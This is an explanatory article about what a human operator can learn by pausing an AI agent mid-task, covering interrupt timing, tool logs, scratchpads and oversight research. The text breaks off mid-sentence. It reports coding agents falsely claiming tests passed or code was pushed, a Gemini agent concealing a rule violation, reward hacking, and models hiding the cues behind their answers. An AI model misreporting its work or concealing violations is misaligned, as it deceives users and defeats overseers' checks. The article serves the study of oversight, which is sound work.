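# What a human operator can learn by pausing an AI agent mid-task

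## What stops when an agent is paused, and what can be read then

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. People use agents to fix software, gather information from websites and administer computers, and one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls that nobody watches. Most agent products let the operator, the person responsible for the run, pause it partway. The operator then has to let the agent continue, correct it or end the run. To decide, the operator can use the text of the session, the agent's written reasoning, a log of its tool calls, sometimes the numbers inside the model, and sometimes a saved state from which to run the agent again.

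What these records can contain depends on how an agent works between steps and how much of it a pause stops.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model, which turns text into more text, and a harness (also called a scaffold), which is the ordinary program around the model that sends it input, runs its tools and keeps the records. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives nearly the same cycle for Claude Code, the equivalent product from Anthropic:

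1. The harness assembles the context: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the history of the session so far.
2. The model processes the context and writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The response often begins with reasoning, and it ends in either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command".
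3. If the response contains a tool call, the harness runs it.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model.
5. The loop ends when the model writes a response with no tool call in it.

The transcript is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and results. The model never accesses a disk or a network directly. It writes a request and the harness carries it out, so there is always a moment when the request has been written but has not yet taken effect.

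Suppose an engineer whose server is nearly full tells an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the folders by size, finds a very large one, writes that it holds old backups, and requests a shell command that would delete it. The engineer pauses the run before the deletion. The folder may hold old backups, as the agent wrote, or it may hold the only copy of live data, because a colleague moved the database there last year and never renamed the folder.

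### Where a pause can fall

If the engineer had pressed the key a little earlier, the model would still have been writing. Stopping it then takes a moment, because finished text sits in queues on its way to the user and the server cannot recall work it has already handed to the processor. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured the delay at NVIDIA on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. Across 18 aborted requests, 170 tokens of abandoned output still reached the receiving application, about nine per abort. In one case, the replacement request had to wait 3.21 seconds while the server finished processing a long input.

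Text that still arrives after a stop is a small problem for the engineer, because the harness acts only on complete tool calls, so half a deletion command deletes nothing. But if the stop lands on the last few tokens of the command, the leftover text could complete it. Zhang and colleagues address this kind of problem with a server that checks again at delivery whether the output still belongs to the current version of the task. They also distinguish between pausing, replacing and cancelling a run, which an operator may trigger with the same key. A paused run may still continue. A replaced or cancelled run may not, and only the replaced run has a successor.

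The most useful time to pause an agent is just before a tool call, because the operator can read the complete command before it takes effect. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) explains that the Codex harness can send the user an approval request and hold the turn until the user allows or denies the call. Anthropic's version also lets programmers attach hooks, small functions that run before a call and can alter or block it. Denying a call does not stop the agent, though. The model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's result, and according to Anthropic it will typically try another approach or report that it could not proceed. An engineer who denies the deletion and says nothing else may next see a request to empty the same folder another way.

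An agent's settings determine whether it waits for a human before acting. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, in manual mode Claude Code asks the user before editing files or running shell commands. In auto mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky, without asking the user. Approval prompts can also lead to fewer prompts later. For example, the Codex prompt that Chen reproduces offers to allow every later command that begins the same way.

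There is a reason products move in this direction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. Of 355,942 tool calls, 1,148 matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as recursive deletions and forced overwrites of shared code. That is 0.3%, so an operator who approved every call by hand would read roughly three hundred others for each one of these. (The patterns would miss some dangerous actions and catch some harmless ones, so the ratio is only a rough guide.)

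If the pause comes later still, when the tool is already running, its effect depends on how the operator interrupts. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running call, but a correction typed and sent with Enter reaches the model only after the running calls finish. An engineer who sees the deletion start and presses Escape keeps whatever the command has not yet reached. If the engineer instead types "wait, not that folder", the model receives the message after the folder is gone. Anthropic notes that if messages are queued when the operator presses Escape, Claude Code sends them next, which restarts the agent without any new instruction.

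### What keeps going regardless

The interrupt key acts on the main loop, but an agent may have started a lot of work outside it. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* describes shell commands that run in the background. The harness starts the command and immediately returns an identification number, and the model does other work while the command runs. A cleanup script started this way would keep deleting while the engineer read the transcript.

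Sub-agents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, are a larger gap. Each has its own context and loop. According to Anthropic, sub-agents in Claude Code start in the background by default, up to 20 can run at once under the standard limit, and they can start sub-agents of their own, down to three layers. A background sub-agent can also leave a shell command running after its own turn has ended. When a background sub-agent needs permission, the prompt appears in the operator's main session, and pressing Escape there denies that single call but leaves the sub-agent running. To kill all the background sub-agents, the operator has to press a different key combination twice within three seconds. The `/tasks` command lists whatever is running in the background of the session and lets the operator stop items one by one. An operator should probably run it first to find out what a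 pause has stopped.

Closing the window does not pause an agent either. Anthropic's *Agent view* describes sessions that continue after the operator detaches from them. The web version of Codex keeps its state on a server, so work continues even if the browser tab closes, according to Chen. Some software also undoes interruptions. In the agent software OpenClaw, recently interrupted sub-agents resume automatically from their saved transcripts when the program that hosts them restarts. This can happen even after a forced kill that left no time to record the shutdown. Automatic resumption is useful after a crash, but it can also restart work that the operator stopped on purpose.

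A pause does not affect anything the agent has already sent, including emails, payments, requests to other companies' servers and changes to a live database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely and at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. It recommends that developers build those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, which rules out a stop that works only if the model reads the request and complies. It also treats reversal as a separate duty from halting, and assigns it to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. For the disk-space agent, that is the engineer's company, regardless of who built the model.

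### What is left of the model during a pause

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how a language model generates text: the model predicts the next token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats. Each prediction is one pass of computation over the text so far. The model computes nothing between passes, so a paused agent is not holding a thought, and the length of the pause does not affect the next token. The same is true between steps of the agent's loop. Bolin explains that Codex sends the entire history with every request and does not rely on any memory of the session on the server.

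Each pass produces activations, the numbers computed inside the model as it processes text. To save time, servers use a KV cache to store two kinds of activation, keys and values, for every earlier token. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this cache adds no information to the text. Keys and values are computed from the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model reads and updates for each token, with weights that stay fixed while the model runs. Anyone with the weights and the exact text can therefore recompute them.

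The test used six open-weight models of up to 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable next token, and the two outputs were identical for every model. The models are small, but the argument depends on architecture rather than size. In layers that attend only to a recent window of text, rebuilding the keys from saved vectors also requires each token's position within the window.

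In practice, exact equality requires the arithmetic to run in the same order each time, which a busy server that processes many users' requests together does not guarantee. Zhang and colleagues treat fixed-order arithmetic as a special mode for cases that need exact equality. Most products also draw the next token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, so restarting a run from the same text can produce a different continuation.

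The state of a paused agent consists of text, activations that follow from the text, and the outside environment, such as files, databases, web pages and other people's inboxes. Only the environment can change while the operator reads. In the disk-space case, another program may write to the folder during the pause and make the transcript's size listing out of date. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), an evaluation of web agents built on six models, found that interrupted agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions and failed to reconcile the state of the website with the user's new instruction. Resuming therefore carries its own risk, even when the operator's correction is right.

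The saved transcript can differ from the text the model is working from. When a session nears the limit on how many tokens the model can accept at once, the harness compacts it, replacing the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. If the engineer's first message included "leave everything under /data alone", the saved transcript could still contain that line after the model's context had lost it. Codex uses a form of compaction that adds an encrypted item to the context, which the customer cannot read. Bolin describes this item as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the earlier conversation.

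### Five records and who can read them

Which records an operator can read depends on the operator's position. An ordinary customer uses a model hosted on the developer's servers. A company can instead download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on its own machines. The developer of a hosted model has the weights and receives the text that customers send, but usually cannot see the customers' disks.

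| Record | Ordinary customer | Company running open weights | Developer of the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes, if the harness saves it | Yes | The text sent to its servers, for as long as it keeps it |
| Scratchpad (the model's written reasoning) | Often only a summary | Full text | Full text, for as long as it keeps it |
| Tool log (the harness's record of calls and results) | Yes, for tools on the customer's own machines | Yes | The calls and results that return to the model |
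| Activations | No | Yes, live or recomputed | Yes, live or recomputed |
| Checkpoint (a saved state for restarting the run) | The conversation and some files | Whatever the company chooses to save | The model's side only |

The transcript is the easiest record to get, but it is less complete than it looks. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. But a sub-agent's tool calls go to a separate file, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default, and the main conversation receives only a summary when the sub-agent finishes. If the disk-space agent had sent a sub-agent to check which folders were safe to delete, the engineer would see only its conclusion in the main conversation and would have to open the separate file to find the evidence.

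Customers have the least access to the scratchpad, also called the chain of thought. For each stretch of reasoning, Codex receives a short summary and an encrypted block. It sends the block back with the next request, and only OpenAI's servers can decrypt it. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, points to research showing that Anthropic and Google return encrypted blocks as well. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in only 11.5% of their recorded sessions, with a median length of 40 characters, which they take as a sign that the text is a summary, not the original reasoning. For customers who have opted out of data retention, OpenAI stores the decryption key but not the encrypted data, so neither side holds the reasoning in readable form.

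The tool log is valuable because the agent doesn't write it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich stress that the harness records each call as it happens, whereas the agent writes both the plan and the final report. Operators should check that they are reading the actual tool log and not the agent's description of its actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays text descriptions of its actions with summaries in between. One participant ordering food read in this display that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Even an actual tool log can mislead in a similar way, because it records what a command returned, which can differ from what the command did.

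Checkpoints vary in how much they save. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before its editing tools change them, and the user can rewind to an earlier point. According to Anthropic, the snapshots leave out files changed by shell commands, most edits by sub-agents, and changes the user makes outside the program. They also don't cover remote systems such as databases. Rewinding would restore the conversation in which the agent asked to delete the engineer's folder, but not the folder itself, because the agent would have deleted it with a shell command. A checkpoint that also covered the disk would have to come from whoever runs the server.

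At the moment of the pause, the five records in the disk-space case would contain roughly this:

- Transcript: the request to free space, the list of folders by size, and the agent's sentence that the large one holds old backups.
- Scratchpad: the steps from the folder's name to the decision to delete it, perhaps including a doubt that never reached the visible message.
- Tool log: the listing command and its output, and no command that opened the folder, looked for a second copy or checked whether a program was using the files.
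- Activations: numbers from which a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from them, might estimate whether the model was treating the deletion as risky.
- Checkpoint: the session just before the deletion, ready for a second run to see whether the agent makes the same request again.

None of these records shows whether the folder is the only copy. The agent never checked, so the fact is not in its text and can't be recovered from activations computed from that text. Asking the agent would not help much either. Claude Code has a command for side questions, but the model answers them from the existing conversation without tools, so it would only give the folder's name and some reasoning about it. The records can show the engineer that nobody has checked, which is a good reason to open the folder and look for the answer on the disk.

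### When a pause is worth making

The standard measure of this in decision theory is the value of information, which is how much better a person's decisions turn out, on average, with a piece of information than without it. Information that could not change the decision has a value of zero.

In an example with invented numbers, the deletion has a 0.005 probability of destroying live data, which would be a loss of 100. Stopping the agent causes a loss of 1, from delay and work the engineer has to do by hand. An engineer who never looks should let the agent continue, because the average loss from continuing is 0.005 × 100 = 0.50, which is less than the loss of 1 from stopping.

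Now let the engineer pause and check. The check has a detection rate of 80%, meaning that it flags 80% of the harmful deletions, and a false alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The engineer stops whenever it flags something. The average cost now has three parts:

- harmful deletions that the check misses: 0.005 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.10
- harmful deletions that the engineer stops: 0.005 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.004
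- harmless deletions that the engineer stops for nothing: 0.995 × 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.05

The total falls from 0.50 to about 0.15, so the pause saves about 0.35 before subtracting the cost of the engineer's time. If reading the records costs more than about a third of what stopping the agent would cost, the pause loses money on average.

With p for the probability of harm, H for its cost, S for the cost of stopping, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the value of such a pause is

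V = p × d × (H − S) − (1 − p) × f × S

as long as continuing is the better choice for someone who does not look. The formula assumes that a stop prevents the whole harm, which is where the timing of the pause comes in. If the deletion is already half done, H has to shrink to the part that the engineer can still save. If the data is gone, detection is worth nothing.

| What the operator does at the pause | Average cost | Value of the pause |
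|---|---|---|
| Uses a check with 80% detection and 5% false alarms | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Reads the records and catches 10%, with no false alarms | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Always continues | 0.50 | 0 |

Most of the value depends on the detection rate, which depends on both the record and its reader. Experiments have measured how often people notice problems in a record. If a reader notices a problem only one time in ten, a log that plainly shows it is worth 0.05 to that reader, and a false alarm rate of 5% would cancel the whole benefit through unnecessary stops.

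By the same arithmetic, a finding changes the decision to continue only if it raises the probability of harm above 1%, the point where the expected harm equals the loss from stopping. In this example, a flag from the check raises the probability from 0.5% to about 7%, so the engineer should stop. If the check raises no flag, the probability falls to about 0.1%, and the engineer should continue. A finding that raised the probability from 0.5% to 0.8% would be evidence of risk, but the engineer should still continue.

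A pause is informative if some possible finding would change what the operator does next, even if that finding doesn't turn up. With the 80% check, the engineer still lets the agent continue about 95 times in 100, so a 95% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Their record looks much like that of someone who approves everything, but the engineer would not let the agent continue if the check found a problem.

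Oversight theatre is a check that looks like oversight but would end the same way whether or not something was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reach a related conclusion about agent displays in general, that describing and summarising the agent's steps does not adequately support verification and creates an "illusion of accountability". A pause is theatre if the operator always continues, but it can also be theatre if an attentive operator reads the wrong thing. If the engineer allows the deletion because the agent's sentence about old backups seems reasonable, the pause was theatre, since the agent would have written the same sentence if the folder had held the live database. Listing which programs have files open in that folder takes about as long as reading the sentence, and a running database would appear in the list.

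## Tool logs compared with the agent's own account: evidence from recorded sessions

An agent writes a plan before it acts, comments as it works and a report when it finishes. The harness records the tool calls separately, so researchers can compare what the agent wrote with what it ran. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions from developers who opted into logging.

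Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, 82.9% of which used Claude Code. From each session they took the stated plan, the tool log and the agent's last message to the user, which they treated as its report. They used a language model to split the plans into steps and the reports into claims. They then sorted the steps, claims and tool calls into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, so that they could compare the agent's statements with its tool calls.

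### How much of the work reaches the report

Their main measure is omission, the share of tool calls that no claim in the report refers to. If the log has n calls and the claims match m of them,

omission = 1 − m / n

Suppose the disk-space agent had not been paused and had finished after ten tool calls. Six listed folders, three deleted something and one measured the free space. The agent reports that it deleted the old backups and confirmed that 400 GB is free. Those two claims match two calls, so omission is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The eight calls it left out include two deletions, which count the same as the folder listings in this formula.

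Across 5,115 real sessions, reports left out an average of 90.6% of the agent's tool calls. Much of this is because the reports were short and each claim could be matched to at most one call. The median session had 59 calls and the median report had four claims. A report with four claims can't cover more than 7% of 59 calls, even if one of the claims is "I updated all the tests" and truthfully describes twenty edits. The omission rate was also a poor guide to which sessions had gone wrong, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

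Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They scored each list against the log with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were in the log with the share of logged actions that were listed, and is low if either share is low. The mean was 0.202, so they state that a reader of the report recovers about a fifth of the log. Length also limits this score, since a list of four correct actions for a 59-call session would get only 0.13.

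Both results show that an operator cannot reconstruct a run from its report. Neither shows that the report is wrong.

### Reports that follow the plan

The comparison between the agent's plan and the log is more worrying for an operator. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found the longest series of planned steps that also occurs in the same order in the log, and measured divergence as the share of planned steps outside that series. If the plan is to read, write and execute, and the agent only reads and executes, divergence is one third. Mean divergence over 2,646 sessions was 0.36. Developers were no more likely to correct the agent's code after it departed from the plan, so the departures were not a bad sign in themselves.

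For the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the researchers calculated how much of the report's sequence of actions also occurred in the plan, and subtracted how much of it occurred in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan than to the work. The median was zero, so reports did not lean towards the plan in general. But the result rose as agents departed further from their plans (a rank correlation of 0.55), and controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed this. Reports tracked the log when agents followed their plans, but resembled the plan more than the log when agents departed furthest from it.

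The measure is coarse, because four claims sorted into six types can only match in a few ways. It also covers only the kind and order of actions, not whether the claims are true. The data cannot explain why the drift happens, but they suggest that comparing a report with the plan is a weak check. An engineer might approve a plan to list the folders, check which are in use and delete the rest. If the agent skipped the middle step, its report could still read like the plan.

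### Claims the log does not support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims. They used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't classify, then coded 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model judged 66 of them supported, while the researchers judged 36 supported. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.185. The model's verdicts put the share of unsupported claims in the full data at 35.3%, but the researchers treat that figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it because the model's errors mostly favoured the agent. The hand-coded claims can't be used to calculate a better rate because the sample was stratified by the model's verdicts.

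One agent reported "All tests pass" though it had only searched the test files for text and never run a test. Another reported pushing its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. A third reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected an existing test run and some files. An operator could have caught each false report by searching the log for one command.

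Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, used human annotation instead of a model judge. They sampled 435 reports from SWE-chat. One author compared each report with the session's earlier records, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports, or 37.24%, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established.

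An agent's false claims often accompany real work. Yang and colleagues studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user challenged them, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about never received the changes. An operator skimming that log would see real tests and a real push, and would have to compare the push's destination with the request to find the problem.

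A model can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with instructions based on the kinds of error they had found. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2% of the faithful ones. When the same model was asked only to look for unfaithful claims, it flagged 60% of the unfaithful claims and 4% of the faithful ones. So the records usually contain enough to expose a bad claim, but the reader has to know what to look for. These rates may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because they leave out claims that the annotators could not settle and because the team that built the detector also wrote the labels. The detector can also search the whole record, while experiments suggest that people find traces hard to work through.

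*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers objected to in 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The study used a language model to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. Inaccurate self-reporting, meaning that the agent misdescribed the status of its own work, occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, typically because the agent claimed success or completion too early. In 27.56% of the self-reporting episodes, the agent also violated a constraint from the developer, for example by reporting a condition as met when the required file was missing.

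This figure is a share of complaints, not a rate of false reports, because the data leaves out errors that nobody noticed. The evidence is also not fully independent, since 5,785 of the sessions come from SWE-chat. Among the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself in 3% and needed explicit pushback in 91%, so an operator who suspects a claim shouldn't wait for the agent to withdraw it.

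Tang and colleagues found that between February 2025 and April 2026 the number of episodes per user message fell, while the share involving self-reporting problems rose. The rise was not statistically significant within command-line sessions or code-editor sessions taken separately. Command-line sessions became more common over the period, and self-reporting problems made up a larger share of episodes there (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in editors), which may explain part of the rise.

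### Reports in the middle of a run

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied only the last message of each session. Their numbers apply to a pause only if an agent's mid-run summaries resemble its final ones.

More direct evidence comes from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. They had an agent work on 37 software-repair tasks and examined each run at four stops: after the agent investigated the problem, after it wrote a fix, after it ran tests and after it assessed the remaining risks. At each stop a model used the full record to write questions about the state of the task, such as which attempts had failed. A fresh copy of the same model then tried to answer them from some or all of the record. Over 4,799 questions, the results were:

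| What the reader had | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Reports, running comments and command headers | 13,065 | 63.9% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| The full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

A reader with only the latest message could answer about a quarter of the questions. Tool outputs made a large difference. The terminal can collapse or cut long outputs, and a reader with the full record, excluding the agent's reasoning, scored 15 points higher than one with the terminal view, but had four times as much to read. Adding the reasoning raised the score by less than four more points.

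Xu and colleagues also asked a copy of the agent the same questions at each stop. Readers of the agent's reports scored 43 points lower than the copy after the investigation, 47 after the fix, 44 after the tests and 36 at the end. Mid-run reports were therefore less informative than final ones in this experiment, and the assumption behind applying the SWE-chat results to a pause seems to overrate them.

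A model wrote the questions, and some ask for details an operator doesn't need, such as the names of temporary scripts. But the gap between reports and the full record was still 36 points on questions that two models both rated as useful to a supervisor. A separate run of the whole measurement with DeepSeek models gave a gap of about 40 points, close to the original. A limitation that may matter more to operators is that every stop came at the end of a turn, when the agent had just written a report. Someone who interrupts in the middle of a turn may have only an older report and a few running comments.

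In one run, the agent temporarily put the original files back to compare test results with and without its fix. The command crashed before any test ran, leaving the fix out of the working files. The agent noticed, restored its work from a backup and repeated the comparison. Its reports gave the eventual results but left out the crash. An operator who paused the agent between the crash and the restoration would have found the fix missing and could have learned why only from the log.

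### What a tool log contains and what it misses

Companies that run many agents often keep their tool logs in observability tools, which collect records from running software so that engineers can find faults. These tools usually store a run as a tree of timed steps called spans. The span for the whole run contains a span for each model request and each tool call. Honeycomb, which sells such a tool, advises customers to pass the error from a failed tool call up to the enclosing span, so that engineers can see the failure without opening every branch.

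OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for these records. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span for a tool call has fields for the tool's name, an ID, any error, the arguments and the result. The arguments and result are optional, and the default is to record no instructions, inputs or outputs, because they can be large and sensitive. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends recording token counts for a whole run but makes the message history optional.

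With those defaults, the disk-space agent's log would show that a shell tool ran, how long it took and that it returned no error. It would not show the command. An operator who wants to use such a log at a pause has to switch on content recording before the run starts. (The defaults may change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* have moved to a separate repository, and the versions described here carry the label "Development".)

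Even a log with full content may not show what a program did after the agent called it. If the agent runs a script named `cleanup.sh`, the log contains the name and whatever the script printed, which may not include the files it removed. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a database by adding calls to a setup routine and reported that the tables would now exist. The routine discarded every statement it read because each block began with a comment. The log of the edits looked fine, and the user found the fault by restarting the server.

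Effects outside the harness are even harder to verify. Another agent reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" after it pushed a fix. The healthy result came from the previous version, and the new build had not yet started. The operator would have needed to check on the server which version was running. Yang and colleagues had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work.

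The log also omits the reason for a call. A deletion command looks the same whether the agent misread the folder's name, forgot an instruction or knew about the risk and went ahead. In 48.17% of the self-reporting episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the session showed that the report was wrong but not why. The reason may not matter much to an operator deciding about a single command, since the data is gone in all three cases, but it matters more for deciding whether to trust the agent with the rest of the task.

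### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete log can still be hard to use if the important line is one of several hundred. Researchers call the problem of finding that line failure attribution, and they study it mostly in systems where several agents work together. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark, Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. The task is to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If an agent mistakes live data for backups at step 3 and deletes the folder at step 9, correcting either step would save the data, so the decisive error is step 3.

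The best methods in that study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. These results are dated because they come from models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. The amount of human effort required is probably a more lasting finding. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling the failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

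Several follow-up papers address how hard it is to define a right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides 289 expert-annotated cases and accepts several perspectives on each, because people can reasonably disagree about the cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) adds a second score that also accepts answers within a fixed distance of the labelled step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) starts from the observation that the visible symptom may appear well after the mistake that caused it. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) scores every action and picks the one with the lowest score, instead of asking a model to name the step.

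This work transfers poorly to a pause because it starts from runs that have already failed, whereas an operator who pauses a run doesn't know whether it contains an error. Data from failed runs alone also can't show how often a method would raise a false alarm on a run without errors, and the value of a pause depends on that rate. The operator's task is narrower, though. At an approval prompt, the operator only has to find out what the one pending command is based on.

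### Reading the log in the disk-space example

The engineer can check the agent's sentence about old backups by looking for a call that could have established it. Searching the log for the folder's path would find only the size listing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that interfaces automate this check by marking claims about outcomes when no action in the log verifies them.

Whether the missing check is a reason to stop depends on how often the agent usually checks. Suppose a check would always reveal a live database, and the agent would then leave the folder alone. Then all harmful deletion requests, and some harmless ones, would come without a check. In the earlier example, 0.5% of deletions were harmful, and stopping was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above 1%. A missing check raises that probability above 1% only if the agent checks before more than about half of its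 harmless deletions. If it rarely checks, a missing check barely changes the probability.

Instead of stopping the agent, though, the engineer can do something less disruptive and run the missing check, listing the programs that have files open in the folder. The result could change the decision even when the gap in the log is not enough to change it.

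## Written reasoning: experiments on what the scratchpad reveals and leaves out

A tool log omits the reason for a call, so an operator has to look for it in the scratchpad. The scratchpad's reliability depends mostly on how hard the step was. A model has to write out a long calculation, but it can make an easy decision without writing anything down.

### Reasoning text as working memory

A model has a fixed number of layers, and each new token takes one pass through them. That limits how many steps of a problem the model can work through before it outputs the token. If the problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result, which then goes back in at the first layer with the rest of the text. Similarly, most people can multiply 7 by 8 in their heads but need paper for 4,827 × 963, and anyone who sees the paper afterwards can check the partial products and find any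 mistake.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) presents models' written reasoning as an opportunity for AI safety. Because models reason in human language, a monitor can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The monitor in this research is usually a second model that reads the first one's records and flags problems. The paper also calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods.

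Early results were encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which is earning credit for a task through a shortcut, such as changing a test so that broken code passes. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, while o3-mini worked on coding tasks. GPT-4o could be far more effective at detecting reward hacking when it read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs.

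The scratchpad can also reveal what the agent's answer conceals. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent from an official Google tutorial that had to follow an explicit rule. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent broke the rule in 80% of runs while giving an answer that looked compliant. In its reasoning, the model recognised the rule and that it was allowed to decline, and wrote about concealing the violation. An operator who saw only the answer would have had no reason to pause the agent.

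### The hint experiment

Nothing forces a scratchpad to include everything that influenced the model. Training mostly rewards good answers and actions, and a model can produce those without a complete explanation. Researchers test for missing causes by adding one themselves:

1. They ask a model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a cue in the prompt, such as a note claiming that the answer is B.
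3. They select the runs in which the answer changed to B.
4. They count how many of the scratchpads in those runs mention the note.

Suppose the note moves 30 answers out of 100 to B, and 12 of those 30 scratchpads mention it. The other 18, or 60%, left out something that changed the answer. (A few answers would have moved anyway, because the model picks its words partly at random, so a careful version also measures how often answers change without the note.)

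Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave biased answers without mentioning the source of the bias. In 2025 Anthropic gave hints to models trained to reason at length, and these models also often used a hint without mentioning it. Anthropic has since said that its researchers treat reasoning transcripts cautiously when they investigate bad behaviour, and that they check how nearby runs changed what the model did.

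METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that such results understate how much scratchpads reveal. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so there is no reason to expect the scratchpad to show any working. When METR used hints that took several steps to exploit, the scratchpad nearly always showed the model exploiting them. On this view, the original experiment mostly measures what happens on easy steps.

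In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) put the cue into the reasoning itself. They chose 50 requests for lists of five, each with one item that almost always appeared. For example, more than 99% of lists of the greatest scientists of the 20th century included Einstein. They then inserted into the model's scratchpad a sentence with an instruction to leave Einstein out and either a mild reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). They let the model continue as if it had written the sentence, then asked it why Einstein was missing.

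| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the usual item, no cue | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the usual item, mild cue | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Lists with the usual item, extreme cue | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Answers that admitted the mild cue | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Answers that admitted the extreme cue | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The inserted sentence changed most of the lists, so the content of a scratchpad affects what a model does next. But when asked, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The admission rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers seem to have asked after every inserted cue, even in runs where the model had listed Einstein anyway and had nothing to admit. Leaving those runs out could raise DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild cues from 35% to as much as 63%, but its rate for extreme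 cues would still be only about 7%.

Someone reading the scratchpad would have found the true reason, while someone asking the model would usually have received a different explanation. The experiment therefore gives some reason to trust scratchpads over self-reports. However, the setup differed from an agent's normal work because the models only wrote lists and the researchers supplied the reason.

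### How much the reasoning adds

The hint experiment sets a stricter standard than an operator needs, because the engineer only needs to know whether something is wrong, not everything that influenced the agent. OpenAI measures this more directly, with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes the tests. One model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer, which steps it took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The researchers then compare the monitor's answers with independent labels.

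The score combines the detection rate with the false alarm rate:

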